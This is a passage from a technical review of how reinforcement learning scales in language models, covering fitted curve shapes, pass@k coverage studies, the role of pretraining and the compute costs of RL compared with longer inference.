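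Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas fit almost equally well. For scores averaged across tests, both had an R² above 0.99, meaning they accounted for more than 99% of the variation. R² was lower on individual tests, at about 0.85 to 0.99, because averaging smooths out noise. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both subjects began to level off, and the line increasingly overestimated its scores on two mathematics tests and a planning test. In general, forecasts for mathematics held up well at twice the compute, but forecasts for programming and planning were less reliable.

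The ceilings from these shorter runs are much less reliable than the fits. For the mathematics-only model, the best fit on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, had a ceiling of exactly 100%, the highest value that Cheng and colleagues allowed. The fit to its scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, had the same ceiling and a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours, hundreds of times the compute the run had used. For the model trained on both subjects, the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38% when it was measured in training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating such values as long-run limits.

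They also explain mathematically why both formulas work. In a simplified model of RL, the language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and training on a single problem gradually shifts probability towards strategies that work. Both the S-curve and the line approximate the resulting growth, with an error roughly proportional to the square of the range covered. The proof therefore supports using either one for short forecasts but gives no reason to prefer one for long forecasts.

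The evidence that gains approach a ceiling is better than the evidence that they follow a straight line indefinitely, because ScaleRL is the only published comparison that ran far beyond the midpoint of the curve, and its gains began to flatten. The studies that report straight lines mostly covered the steep part of the curve. Shen and colleagues say they used a line because most of their runs had stopped too early to locate a ceiling.

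### How the choice of score changes the shape

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a third shape. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Instead of the pass rate they fitted the error rate L, the share of held-out problems that the model got wrong:

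log L = −k × log C + E

Here k measures how efficiently the model learns and E sets the starting point. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by the same factor. With an invented k of 0.1, an error rate of 60% falls to 48%, then 38%, then 30%. The gains are 12, 10 and 8 points, so each further multiple of compute buys less, but the only ceiling is a perfect score. (Cheng and colleagues list this study among those that fit a line to the score, which isn't quite right, since the line is in the logarithm of the error.)

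The formula fitted closely, with R² above 0.99, and also worked for the Llama 3 models. Yet the best models in the two families still got about 41% and 50% of the problems wrong. Tan and colleagues describe the straight trend as a feature of the period of rapid improvement, so their result doesn't conflict with later flattening. Their cap of 4,096 tokens per answer, far lower than in the ScaleRL runs, may also have limited what the models could do with more training.

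A score without a maximum can remove the bend in the curve altogether. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied agents that play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, rather than language models. The usual score, the average reward per game, was hard to forecast, so they used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Two agents play the same levels separately, the one with the higher reward on a level wins it, and the wins determine the ratings.

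Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with each tenfold increase adding 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another would therefore beat it on nearly four levels out of five. Extrapolating this line gave reliable forecasts up to a hundredfold increase in compute, but extrapolating average reward did not.

Zheng and colleagues looked for the best model size at each level of compute, so the agents grew along with the training, and the result doesn't show that RL on a fixed model can avoid a ceiling. But it does show that part of a curve's shape comes from the scoring. Rewards in a game may come in uneven amounts, and a rising pass rate has to slow before it reaches 100%. That limit can't fully explain ScaleRL's curves, which levelled off at 61% to 71%, but we don't know what those runs would look like on an open-ended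 scale. The remaining problems were presumably the hardest, and a point gained near the ceiling may represent more improvement than one gained earlier.

### Model size and pretraining

The ScaleRL experiments compared only two models, which differed in several ways. Shen and colleagues designed a cleaner comparison using chess, where small models can play reasonably well and training takes little compute. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, showed them examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

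Most of these runs never reached a plateau. The exceptions were ten runs with 20-million-parameter models that had the same architecture and the same kind of RL but different amounts of pretraining. Their fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%. Better-pretrained models levelled off higher, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation.

Pretraining also affected how much models gained from RL. Across 36 chess runs with four model sizes, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them after a large amount of RL. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues checked this on mathematics by applying RL to 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. More pretraining again gave a higher score at the same RL compute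 and a steeper slope. These are small models, and predictions were worse when the researchers forecast the largest size from the smaller ones. Still, the chess and mathematics results agree with each other and with the comparison between Scout and the smaller model in the ScaleRL experiments.

Shen and colleagues then used their formula to calculate the best way to divide a growing budget between pretraining and RL. As the budget grew, successively larger models became the best choice, and the best share for RL rose from about 20% to 28%. This is a small, simulated version of progress through successive curves, although each new curve came from a larger model trained in the same way, not from a new paradigm.

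Model size has diminishing returns of its own. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, larger models learned more efficiently, following

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where N is the number of parameters, K_max is the highest possible efficiency, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. The improvement became noticeably smaller beyond 32 billion parameters. At the start of training, the 32-billion-parameter model was even ahead of the 72-billion one for the same compute, because a smaller model can complete more training steps. This levelling off rests on the step from 32 to 72 billion, however, since the Qwen2.5 family has no larger model to test.

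### Repeated problems and familiar tests

The ScaleRL runs repeated the same 52,000 training problems. The long run lasted 7,400 steps, and a full pass through the problems takes only about 1,100 steps even at the smallest batch size in the table. The recipe also removed problems once the model found them easy, which left fewer to learn from as training went on. Some of the flattening could therefore come from a shortage of suitable problems. This is more plausible because the small model improved again when Zeng and colleagues gave it freshly generated problems.

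Repeating problems may do little damage by itself. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant and varied how often the model saw each problem. Up to 25 repetitions made no significant difference, but at 100 the model began to overfit, meaning that it learned those particular problems at the expense of its performance on new ones. Training is more likely to run short of problems at the right difficulty. Nobody has yet published a run as long as ScaleRL's with a steady supply of new, harder problems. Such a run would show how much of the 64.5% ceiling is due to the data.

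The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so a smooth curve on them is weak evidence of how the model will do on other kinds of work. Khatri and colleagues found similar trends on the AIME exam, but with smaller batches, progress on outside tests stalled early while the held-out pass rate was still rising. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics raised scores on other mathematics tests, barely helped with programming or science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. A model can therefore keep improving predictably on the problems its developers measure after it has stopped improving, or begun to get worse, at something else.

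## Does RL add abilities, or make existing ones more reliable?

When RL raises a model's score, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent at problems it already solved occasionally. If RL only improves consistency, the base model limits how much RL can help, and a developer who reaches that limit has to build a better base model. Such a limit could also partly explain why the ScaleRL runs levelled off so far short of a perfect score. In the small open models that researchers can test, most of the gain seems to come from consistency, but there are exceptions, and there is little evidence on frontier models.

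### Counting problems a model can solve at all

Researchers use pass@k to separate the two effects. It is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, but when k is in the hundreds, pass@k also counts problems the model solves only rarely, and researchers call it the model's coverage.

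Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model solves each of six problems in 30% of its attempts and each of the other four in 1%. RL raises the success rate to 90% on the first six but lowers it to 0.01% on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 54% |
| 10 | 62% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 64% |

RL tripled the model's accuracy, but the base model overtakes it when both get nine attempts per problem. The trained model hasn't completely lost the ability to solve the four hard problems, since it would almost certainly solve them too with 100,000 attempts. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can do within a given number of attempts. It can't show that a model is incapable of solving a problem, because even random typing would produce a correct solution with enough attempts.

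### The crossing curves

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for a range of open models, most of them trained by other groups. For mathematics, they used five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested two programming models and one that answers questions about images.

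The RL versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the 2024 AIME exam, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, another RL-trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

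Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems. On new problems from the same collection, the results were:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, during which coverage barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by 3.2 points and coverage fell by 4.4 points. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms at that earlier stage, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, with some scores slightly above the base model's and others slightly below. The evidence that coverage failed to grow is stronger than the evidence that it always shrinks.

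Even if the base model does set the ceiling, the trained models were far below it. The base model could solve 69% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model solved 28% on the first try. Solving all of that 69% reliably would more than double the trained model's accuracy. All six algorithms left a gap of more than 40 points, so a run that flattens at this level probably still has room to improve within the base model's abilities.

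Yue and colleagues suggest that coverage doesn't grow because there are far too many possible texts to explore. The model has to start from the patterns it learned in pretraining, and attempts that stray far from them are usually nonsense and get no reward. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch and found its own strategies, had far fewer options to search. The loss of variety during RL also contributes. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's choices more random until its entropy matched the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

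They found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, does extend coverage. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. The small model could learn from solutions it would have been very unlikely to write itself.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that lucky answers make base models look more capable than they are. They retested the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model and its base model, counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and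 the answer were right. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems.

With ordinary pass@k, Wen and colleagues found the same crossing that Yue and colleagues had. With the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 exam is the better test, because it came out after the base model's training data ended. On two easier tests the measure made less difference, since the base model solved most problems properly within a few attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. Its training had covered only mathematics with whole-number answers.

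They also explain how rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. Then 26% of all attempts are right. In the GRPO formula, an attempt with correct reasoning gets an average advantage of +1.46 and one with flawed reasoning gets −0.36, even though the reward depends only on the answer. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, as long as some attempts already contain it. The argument doesn't show how a model could discover reasoning that it never produces, so it is compatible with the view that RL selects among existing abilities.

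Lucky answers can explain only part of the crossing. The curves also crossed for programming, where a program has to pass every test, which is very hard to do by luck. Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest problems their models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of six AIME problems. But the AIME sample is tiny, and Wen and colleagues relied on a judge that makes mistakes, so it isn't clear how much of the base models' coverage on hard mathematics comes from sound reasoning.

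### Longer training and harder tasks

The best-known opposing result is *ProRL* (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues applied RL for much longer and to more varied tasks. They reported new patterns of reasoning and wider coverage, though they acknowledged that some coverage was lost. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before any real exploration began. *ProRL*'s starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so RL may have been drawing out abilities that came from a much larger model.

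Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because coverage in Yue and colleagues' run fell further as training went on. More recent experiments suggest that the model's success rate before RL matters more. Cheng and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained Qwen model after 200 steps of RL, along with a Gemma model trained on the same problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, especially on mathematics tests, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024 relative to the base model.

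RL did widen coverage on BoxNet, a puzzle about directing agents to move coloured boxes to matching targets. After a short RL run on mathematics alone, the Qwen base model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. RL therefore doesn't always need long training or varied problems to widen coverage, even on an unrelated task.

It was hard to predict whether coverage would rise or fall. On the 2025 AIME exam, the same mathematics training moved the coverage of Qwen and Gemma in opposite directions. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training data reversed the change in its coverage on CodeContests, a programming test. On BoxNet, Gemma's coverage rose even though its accuracy on a single attempt fell.

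### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from the Qwen base model with 16 from its mathematics-trained version on each of 240 questions. A language model identified the strategy behind each answer, such as deriving a formula or searching through every case, and grouped answers that used the same one. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's answers to that question had used. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

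These strategies may not be new to the model. If the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, a set of 16 answers will miss it 44% of the time. So a second set of 16 base answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first. Telling a rare strategy from a new one would take far more base answers.

Cheng and colleagues explain the change with the same simplified model of RL that they used for the shape of the gains. It separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out:

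P(strategy and answer) = P(strategy, given the problem) × P(answer, given the problem and the strategy)

In their analysis, RL eventually keeps the strategies that get the most support from the training problems, in their original proportions, and eliminates the rest. Suppose a base model guesses from a pattern 60% of the time, uses algebra 36% of the time and searches systematically 4% of the time. If training supports algebra and search equally, their shares become 90% and 10%. On a problem that only search can solve, the chance of success within 16 attempts rises from 48% to 81%, assuming the model always carries out the strategy correctly. If training supports only algebra, the model stops using search and can no longer solve that problem. In both cases the model becomes more accurate on the many problems that algebra can solve, but its coverage widens only if training also supports search,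 and otherwise narrows.

Coverage at N attempts depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in N attempts. RL widens coverage if it makes rare but useful strategies more common, and narrows it if it suppresses them. This would explain why coverage rose on BoxNet but fell in Yue and colleagues' tests on mathematics, where the base model already solved most problems occasionally. The list of strategies is fixed in this simplified model, so RL can't invent new ones. The model shows that changing how often existing strategies are used is enough to produce both results, but it can't rule out that real models also learn new strategies.

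The same reasoning covers transfer between subjects. When RL makes a strategy more common on training problems, the strategy also becomes more common on problems the model represents similarly, whether or not it works there. In the experiments, training on mathematics always improved mathematics, but on many other tests the same data improved either Qwen or Gemma and made the other worse. Supervised training on worked solutions reduced performance more, and made Gemma worse on every kind of test outside mathematics. In the theory, RL reinforces every strategy that works on the training problems, whereas supervised training reinforces only the strategies in the worked solutions.

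### Adding a teacher

When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few worked solutions would fix this, using five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests. RL alone lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, but results varied widely. Llama 3.1 fell from 74% to 55% on MATH500, while Qwen3-8B rose from 12% to 37% on the 2025 AIME exam.

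As an alternative to RL alone, Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved very rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of them, and the student imitated these before more RL. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models'. Counting each model separately, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed, but they failed 38 that the base models had solved. So a small amount of outside help widened coverage when RL alone, on average, did not. The limit that the base model imposes may therefore be fairly easy to raise, at least while a stronger model is available to write the solutions. Whoever has the strongest model would need people or some other source to supply them.

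Base models can often already do what RL seems to teach them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving its most likely answer, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short RL training mainly improved the format of the answers, and longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

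### Agents that use tools

An agent can use what it finds in one step to decide on the next, so RL might help it combine steps in ways that the base model wouldn't. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Zhai and colleagues trained the model on 200 questions and gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

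On the sequential questions, the base model was slightly ahead at one attempt, with 36% against 34%, but after 64 attempts the trained model had solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model 77. This is the reverse of the usual crossing. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and missed one that the base model solved. The split was also five to one on questions that needed two independent searches. On a control test of mathematics without the tool, it was three to three, so a few differences arise by chance. If RL made no difference, a combined split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

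A version of the model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the sequential questions. It also tried only about 15 different series of searches per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the RL model. Imitation can therefore narrow coverage too, and the benefit that both Yue and colleagues and Cai and colleagues found may depend on how good and varied the examples are. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL widened coverage by making useful existing strategies more common, which is similar to Cheng and colleagues' theory.

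These tasks are very short, and no published study seems to have measured coverage on tasks that take an agent hours. A survey from the same month, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that RL has still largely failed to take models beyond the limits of their base models. It attributes this to sparse rewards, the huge number of possible actions and models learning only from their own attempts.

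The distinction between ability and reliability is also less clear on such tasks. Suppose a model must get 100 steps right to complete a task. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allowed 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the task 37% of the time. Although it could already do each step, for practical purposes it has gained an ability. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the numbers would be less extreme, but RL may widen coverage on long tasks even if it only makes models more reliable on short ones.

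### From small open models to the frontier

For open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, the evidence suggests that RL mostly makes existing solutions more likely. On mathematics, it seldom increases the number of problems a model can solve in hundreds of attempts, but it can increase the number solved on tasks where the base model nearly always fails. None of the experiments has shown convincingly that RL taught a model a strategy it never used before, but 16 or even 1,024 samples couldn't prove that a strategy was absent before RL.

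Mistral trained a larger model, Magistral Medium, with RL alone and reported a boost of nearly 50% in pass@1 on AIME. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues say that this model, which they consider close to the frontier, showed the same pattern as the smaller ones in a preliminary test. They limit their conclusion to current RL in the open-source community.

Meta found that pass@1 and pass@16 both kept rising during the RL training of Muse Spark, and took this as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety. But 16 attempts are too few to show whether RL added abilities, since base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with RL-trained ones. The scores also came from problems in the training data. Microsoft AI (2026) built MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation and designed its RL to keep improving the model over many thousands of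 steps. It reports gains on mathematics and programming tests for single attempts, so they could come from either new abilities or greater reliability.

Frontier developers also train on far more varied tasks than the open experiments do, and they often mix RL with other training that could add abilities, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of RL. Outsiders usually can't compare the base model with the trained one because they don't have access to the base model. The comparison would be expensive even for the developers. At a million tokens per attempt, 1,024 attempts at a single long task would take about a billion tokens for each model.

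## How much has RL bought in frontier models, and at what price?

Frontier developers rarely publish their RL training curves, so outsiders have had to rely on a handful of charts. In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* used these charts to estimate how much compute RL needs compared with letting a model think for longer. He concluded that RL needs enormous increases in compute to match the gains from longer thinking, and that developers had managed those increases only because they started with so little RL. The estimate is rough, but it led to a forecast that we can now compare with a year of new models.

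### Reading the o1 charts

Ord starts from two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement, one plotting AIME accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, but Ord reads each as covering a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added 30 points for inference and about 16 for RL, so RL needs roughly twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain.

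This gives a simple exchange rate:

equivalent increase in inference compute = √(increase in RL compute)

Increasing RL compute tenfold improves performance about as much as tripling inference compute. A 10,000-fold increase in RL compute matches a 100-fold increase in inference compute, enough to raise a score from 20% to 80%. Ord's rounding slightly overstates the RL compute needed. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, that 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times the compute.

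Ord then checked the rule against other charts. In one from the o3 launch video, accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL, three for o1 and one more for o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the slope on the first chart. OpenAI's other charts show that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts for a tenfold difference in RL. o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science. This would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI hasn't said how much GPT-5 had, so the comparison is weak support.

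The slope for inference has better support than the slope for RL, because the RL training curves all come from one company and one exam. With more inference compute, Anthropic's first reasoning model improved at almost the same rate on AIME, and so did several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, although Ord notes that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

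Ord presumes that the straight lines are the middle parts of larger S-curves, but his argument doesn't depend on a ceiling. Even if the lines stay straight, further gains depend on whether anyone can pay for the next tenfold increase.

### A millionfold increase for one GPT-sized jump

Ord compares RL with pretraining by estimating how much more RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He cites estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that a model needs roughly 1,000 times more inference compute to match the gain from 100 times more training compute. By the square-root rule, matching a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute takes 1,000², or one million, times more RL compute.

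Only the first of these figures describes something developers did. The second is an estimate of how training trades off against inference, and the third extrapolates a slope measured on AIME to general capability, far beyond the range of the charts. Ord calls the result an educated guess.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the slopes, because their ratio is an exponent. If RL compute needs n tenfold increases to match one tenfold increase in inference compute, a GPT-sized jump takes 1,000ⁿ times as much RL compute. With n = 2, that is a million times as much. The unrounded ratio from the o1 charts is about 1.8, which gives 250,000. If a better algorithm doubled the slope for RL, n would fall from 2 to 1 and the jump would take only a thousandfold increase. That would still be very expensive, but people can at least imagine building the data centres for it.

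### What a tenfold increase costs

A developer pays for pretraining and RL together, so the price of more RL depends on how much of the total it already takes up. If RL compute is s times pretraining compute, making it ten times larger multiplies the total by

(1 + 10s) / (1 + s)

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total training compute multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
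| 10% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 |

Ord uses the step from o1 to o3 to illustrate the first row. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining and o3's used 10%, OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold with only about 9% more total training compute. To get the same gain from inference, it would have had to make every answer about three times as long. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

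Public information about RL's share of training compute is scarce. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero and roughly 2.7 million for pretraining its base model, so RL added just under 4%. A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 appeared to show equal amounts of compute for RL and pretraining, but it had no numbers. In October 2025, Ord guessed that RL compute at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was still slightly below pretraining compute.

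*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) covers the newest disclosure, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic didn't say how much of this was RL. Ord puts the pretraining of models from o3's generation at around 10²⁵ operations. If the newer Claude models had at least that much pretraining, those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations used at most nine times as much compute for RL as for pretraining, which is less than one tenfold increase from an equal split between the two.

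Ord estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by October 2025, while total training costs had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. Grok 4 trained on 200,000 chips, and a run a million times larger would need five data centres of that size for each of those chips, along with five years of the world's electricity. Ord therefore expected that a further tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 would bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning, after which cheap RL scaling would end.

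It may still make sense for a developer to spend more on RL than on pretraining. Suppose each has cost one unit so far. Ten times the RL would add nine units, while tripling the length of every answer instead would add twice the current cost of running the model. RL is therefore cheaper if running the model costs more than 4.5 units, or 2.25 times the training bill so far. Since Ord says that developers already spend more on running models than on training them, the first tenfold increase could well pay for itself. The next would add 90 units and make sense only if running the model cost more than 45. This calculation favors RL because it leaves out RL's own tendency to lengthen answers, but it supports Ord's guess that about one more jump is affordable.

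### Better algorithms and cheaper answers

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is the most detailed reply. It accepts that more inference is often a better use of compute than more RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. It adds that RL also lets models solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before, although these usually take many steps and so cost a lot to run.

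Its first objection is that Ord's slopes come from a small number of points on axes without numbers, and outsiders don't know the details that affect such trends. The slope can also change with the algorithm. Epoch AI points to a study of RL in which performance rose more than twice as steeply with a better method as with GRPO, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL in those early models, when it was a small part of the cost. Since then, developers have probably found better methods, and especially better and more varied training tasks.

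This seems to me the most serious problem for the millionfold figure, because doubling the slope would cut it to a thousandfold one. But the ScaleRL experiments showed that a better method may only reach the same ceiling sooner. If most of the newer methods work like that, they save money without raising the ceiling for the same model and tasks.

Epoch AI's second objection is that the running costs Ord describes fall quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, equivalent to a little over fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At those rates,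 a task that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later.

Part of the saving comes from newer chips and better software for running models. Smaller models can also learn from the reasoning of larger ones, and developers can train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI has some doubts about how long the trend will last, because models may need a minimum size to work well as agents. Small models that imitate larger ones also tend to be brittle and to perform better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

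Falling costs help people who want last year's abilities. The price of the newest abilities depends on whether costs fall as fast as the need for computation rises. If each year's hardest tasks take ten times as much computation, the price of frontier performance stays the same when the cost per unit of computation falls tenfold, but doubles every year when it falls only fivefold. We therefore can't tell from the price trend for old abilities whether frontier models will become too expensive to use.

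Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes judging whether a model is expensive by comparing its cost with what a person would charge. Suppose a model does a job for $5 that a person would do for $100, and its successor does a $1,000 job for $50. The successor costs ten times as much per task, but both models cost 5% of what a person would. Redwood Research doesn't count this as inference scaling, because the cost hasn't risen as a fraction of the human cost. Ord's concern applies if a model improves only by using a growing fraction of the human cost, since it will then eventually cost more than the person it was meant to replace.

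Other critics argue that the money spent on long reasoning isn't lost. A developer can collect solutions from long reasoning, keep those that pass a check, and train the next model to reach the same answers with fewer tokens. Some of the spending on inference then also serves as spending on training. Ord responds to arguments of this general kind that he is estimating what developers get from adding more chips. Better methods can help, but they depend on research, and developers can't buy them at a known rate as they can with compute.

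### Dividing the gain between training and thinking

Another of Ord's essays from the same month, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, examines how much of the first reasoning models' improvement came from RL itself. He plotted scores against the number of tokens used and drew a trend line for the reasoning model. The vertical distance from the ordinary model's score to that line is the gain from RL at a fixed number of tokens, and the rise along the line is the gain from thinking for longer.

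On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, Ord found that RL added 6 percentage points at a fixed reasoning length, and reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, RL added 9 points at a fixed length, and Ord attributed 63% of the gain to longer reasoning. On the third benchmark he examined, he attributed 92% to longer reasoning.

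These percentages depend on which change comes first. A model without RL usually can't do much with 30 times as many tokens. If it gained only 2 points from them, lengthening the reasoning first and then adding RL would attribute 2 of the 34 points to longer reasoning and 32 to RL. Ord adds RL first, which attributes 6 points to RL. Most of the gain requires both changes, so there is no single correct way to divide it.

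Which order to use depends on the decision being made. Someone paying for each answer should use Ord's, because the extra 28 points make every answer cost 30 times as much. Someone deciding whether to fund the RL run would care more that nearly all of the 34 points would disappear without it. Ord's figures therefore show that most of RL's benefit comes with a running cost, not that RL contributed little.

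### GPT-4o and o3

The best evidence for how much post-training has added overall comes from models that were almost equally good at predicting text. Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models in November 2026, measured on the company's own code. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He set OpenAI's losses beside scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the values from his charts:

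| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points despite having almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, had a clearly lower loss but scored 12 points lower than o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives something like a lower bound on what a model can do, but little information about the upper bound.

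Anthropic built its index from Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, according to an online summary titled *Epoch AI*, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Still, Epoch AI gives o1 and o3 similar public scores, of 142.7 and 147.1. Its public index rose by about 14 points a year at the frontier after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If a point means about the same on both scales, the 22 points OpenAI gained in the eleven months between the releases of GPT-4o and o3 would take more than a year and a half at the faster rate.

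RL compute can't be credited with all 22 points. A model's loss before post-training doesn't reflect the curated examples it was later trained on or the quality of its RL tasks. o3 also writes far more before it answers. If Ord's shares from the three benchmarks applied here, longer thinking would account for 14 to 20 of the points, and RL at a fixed length for 2 to 8. These are only rough estimates, because the shares come from other models and from ordinary percentage scores.

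o3 used about ten times as much compute as o1 for both RL and inference, and scored 6.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. If Ord's slopes from AIME also held on this index, about two of these points would come from RL and four from inference. The gain was only 4.4 points on the public index, and the uncertainty in each score is a point or two, so even the total is imprecise.

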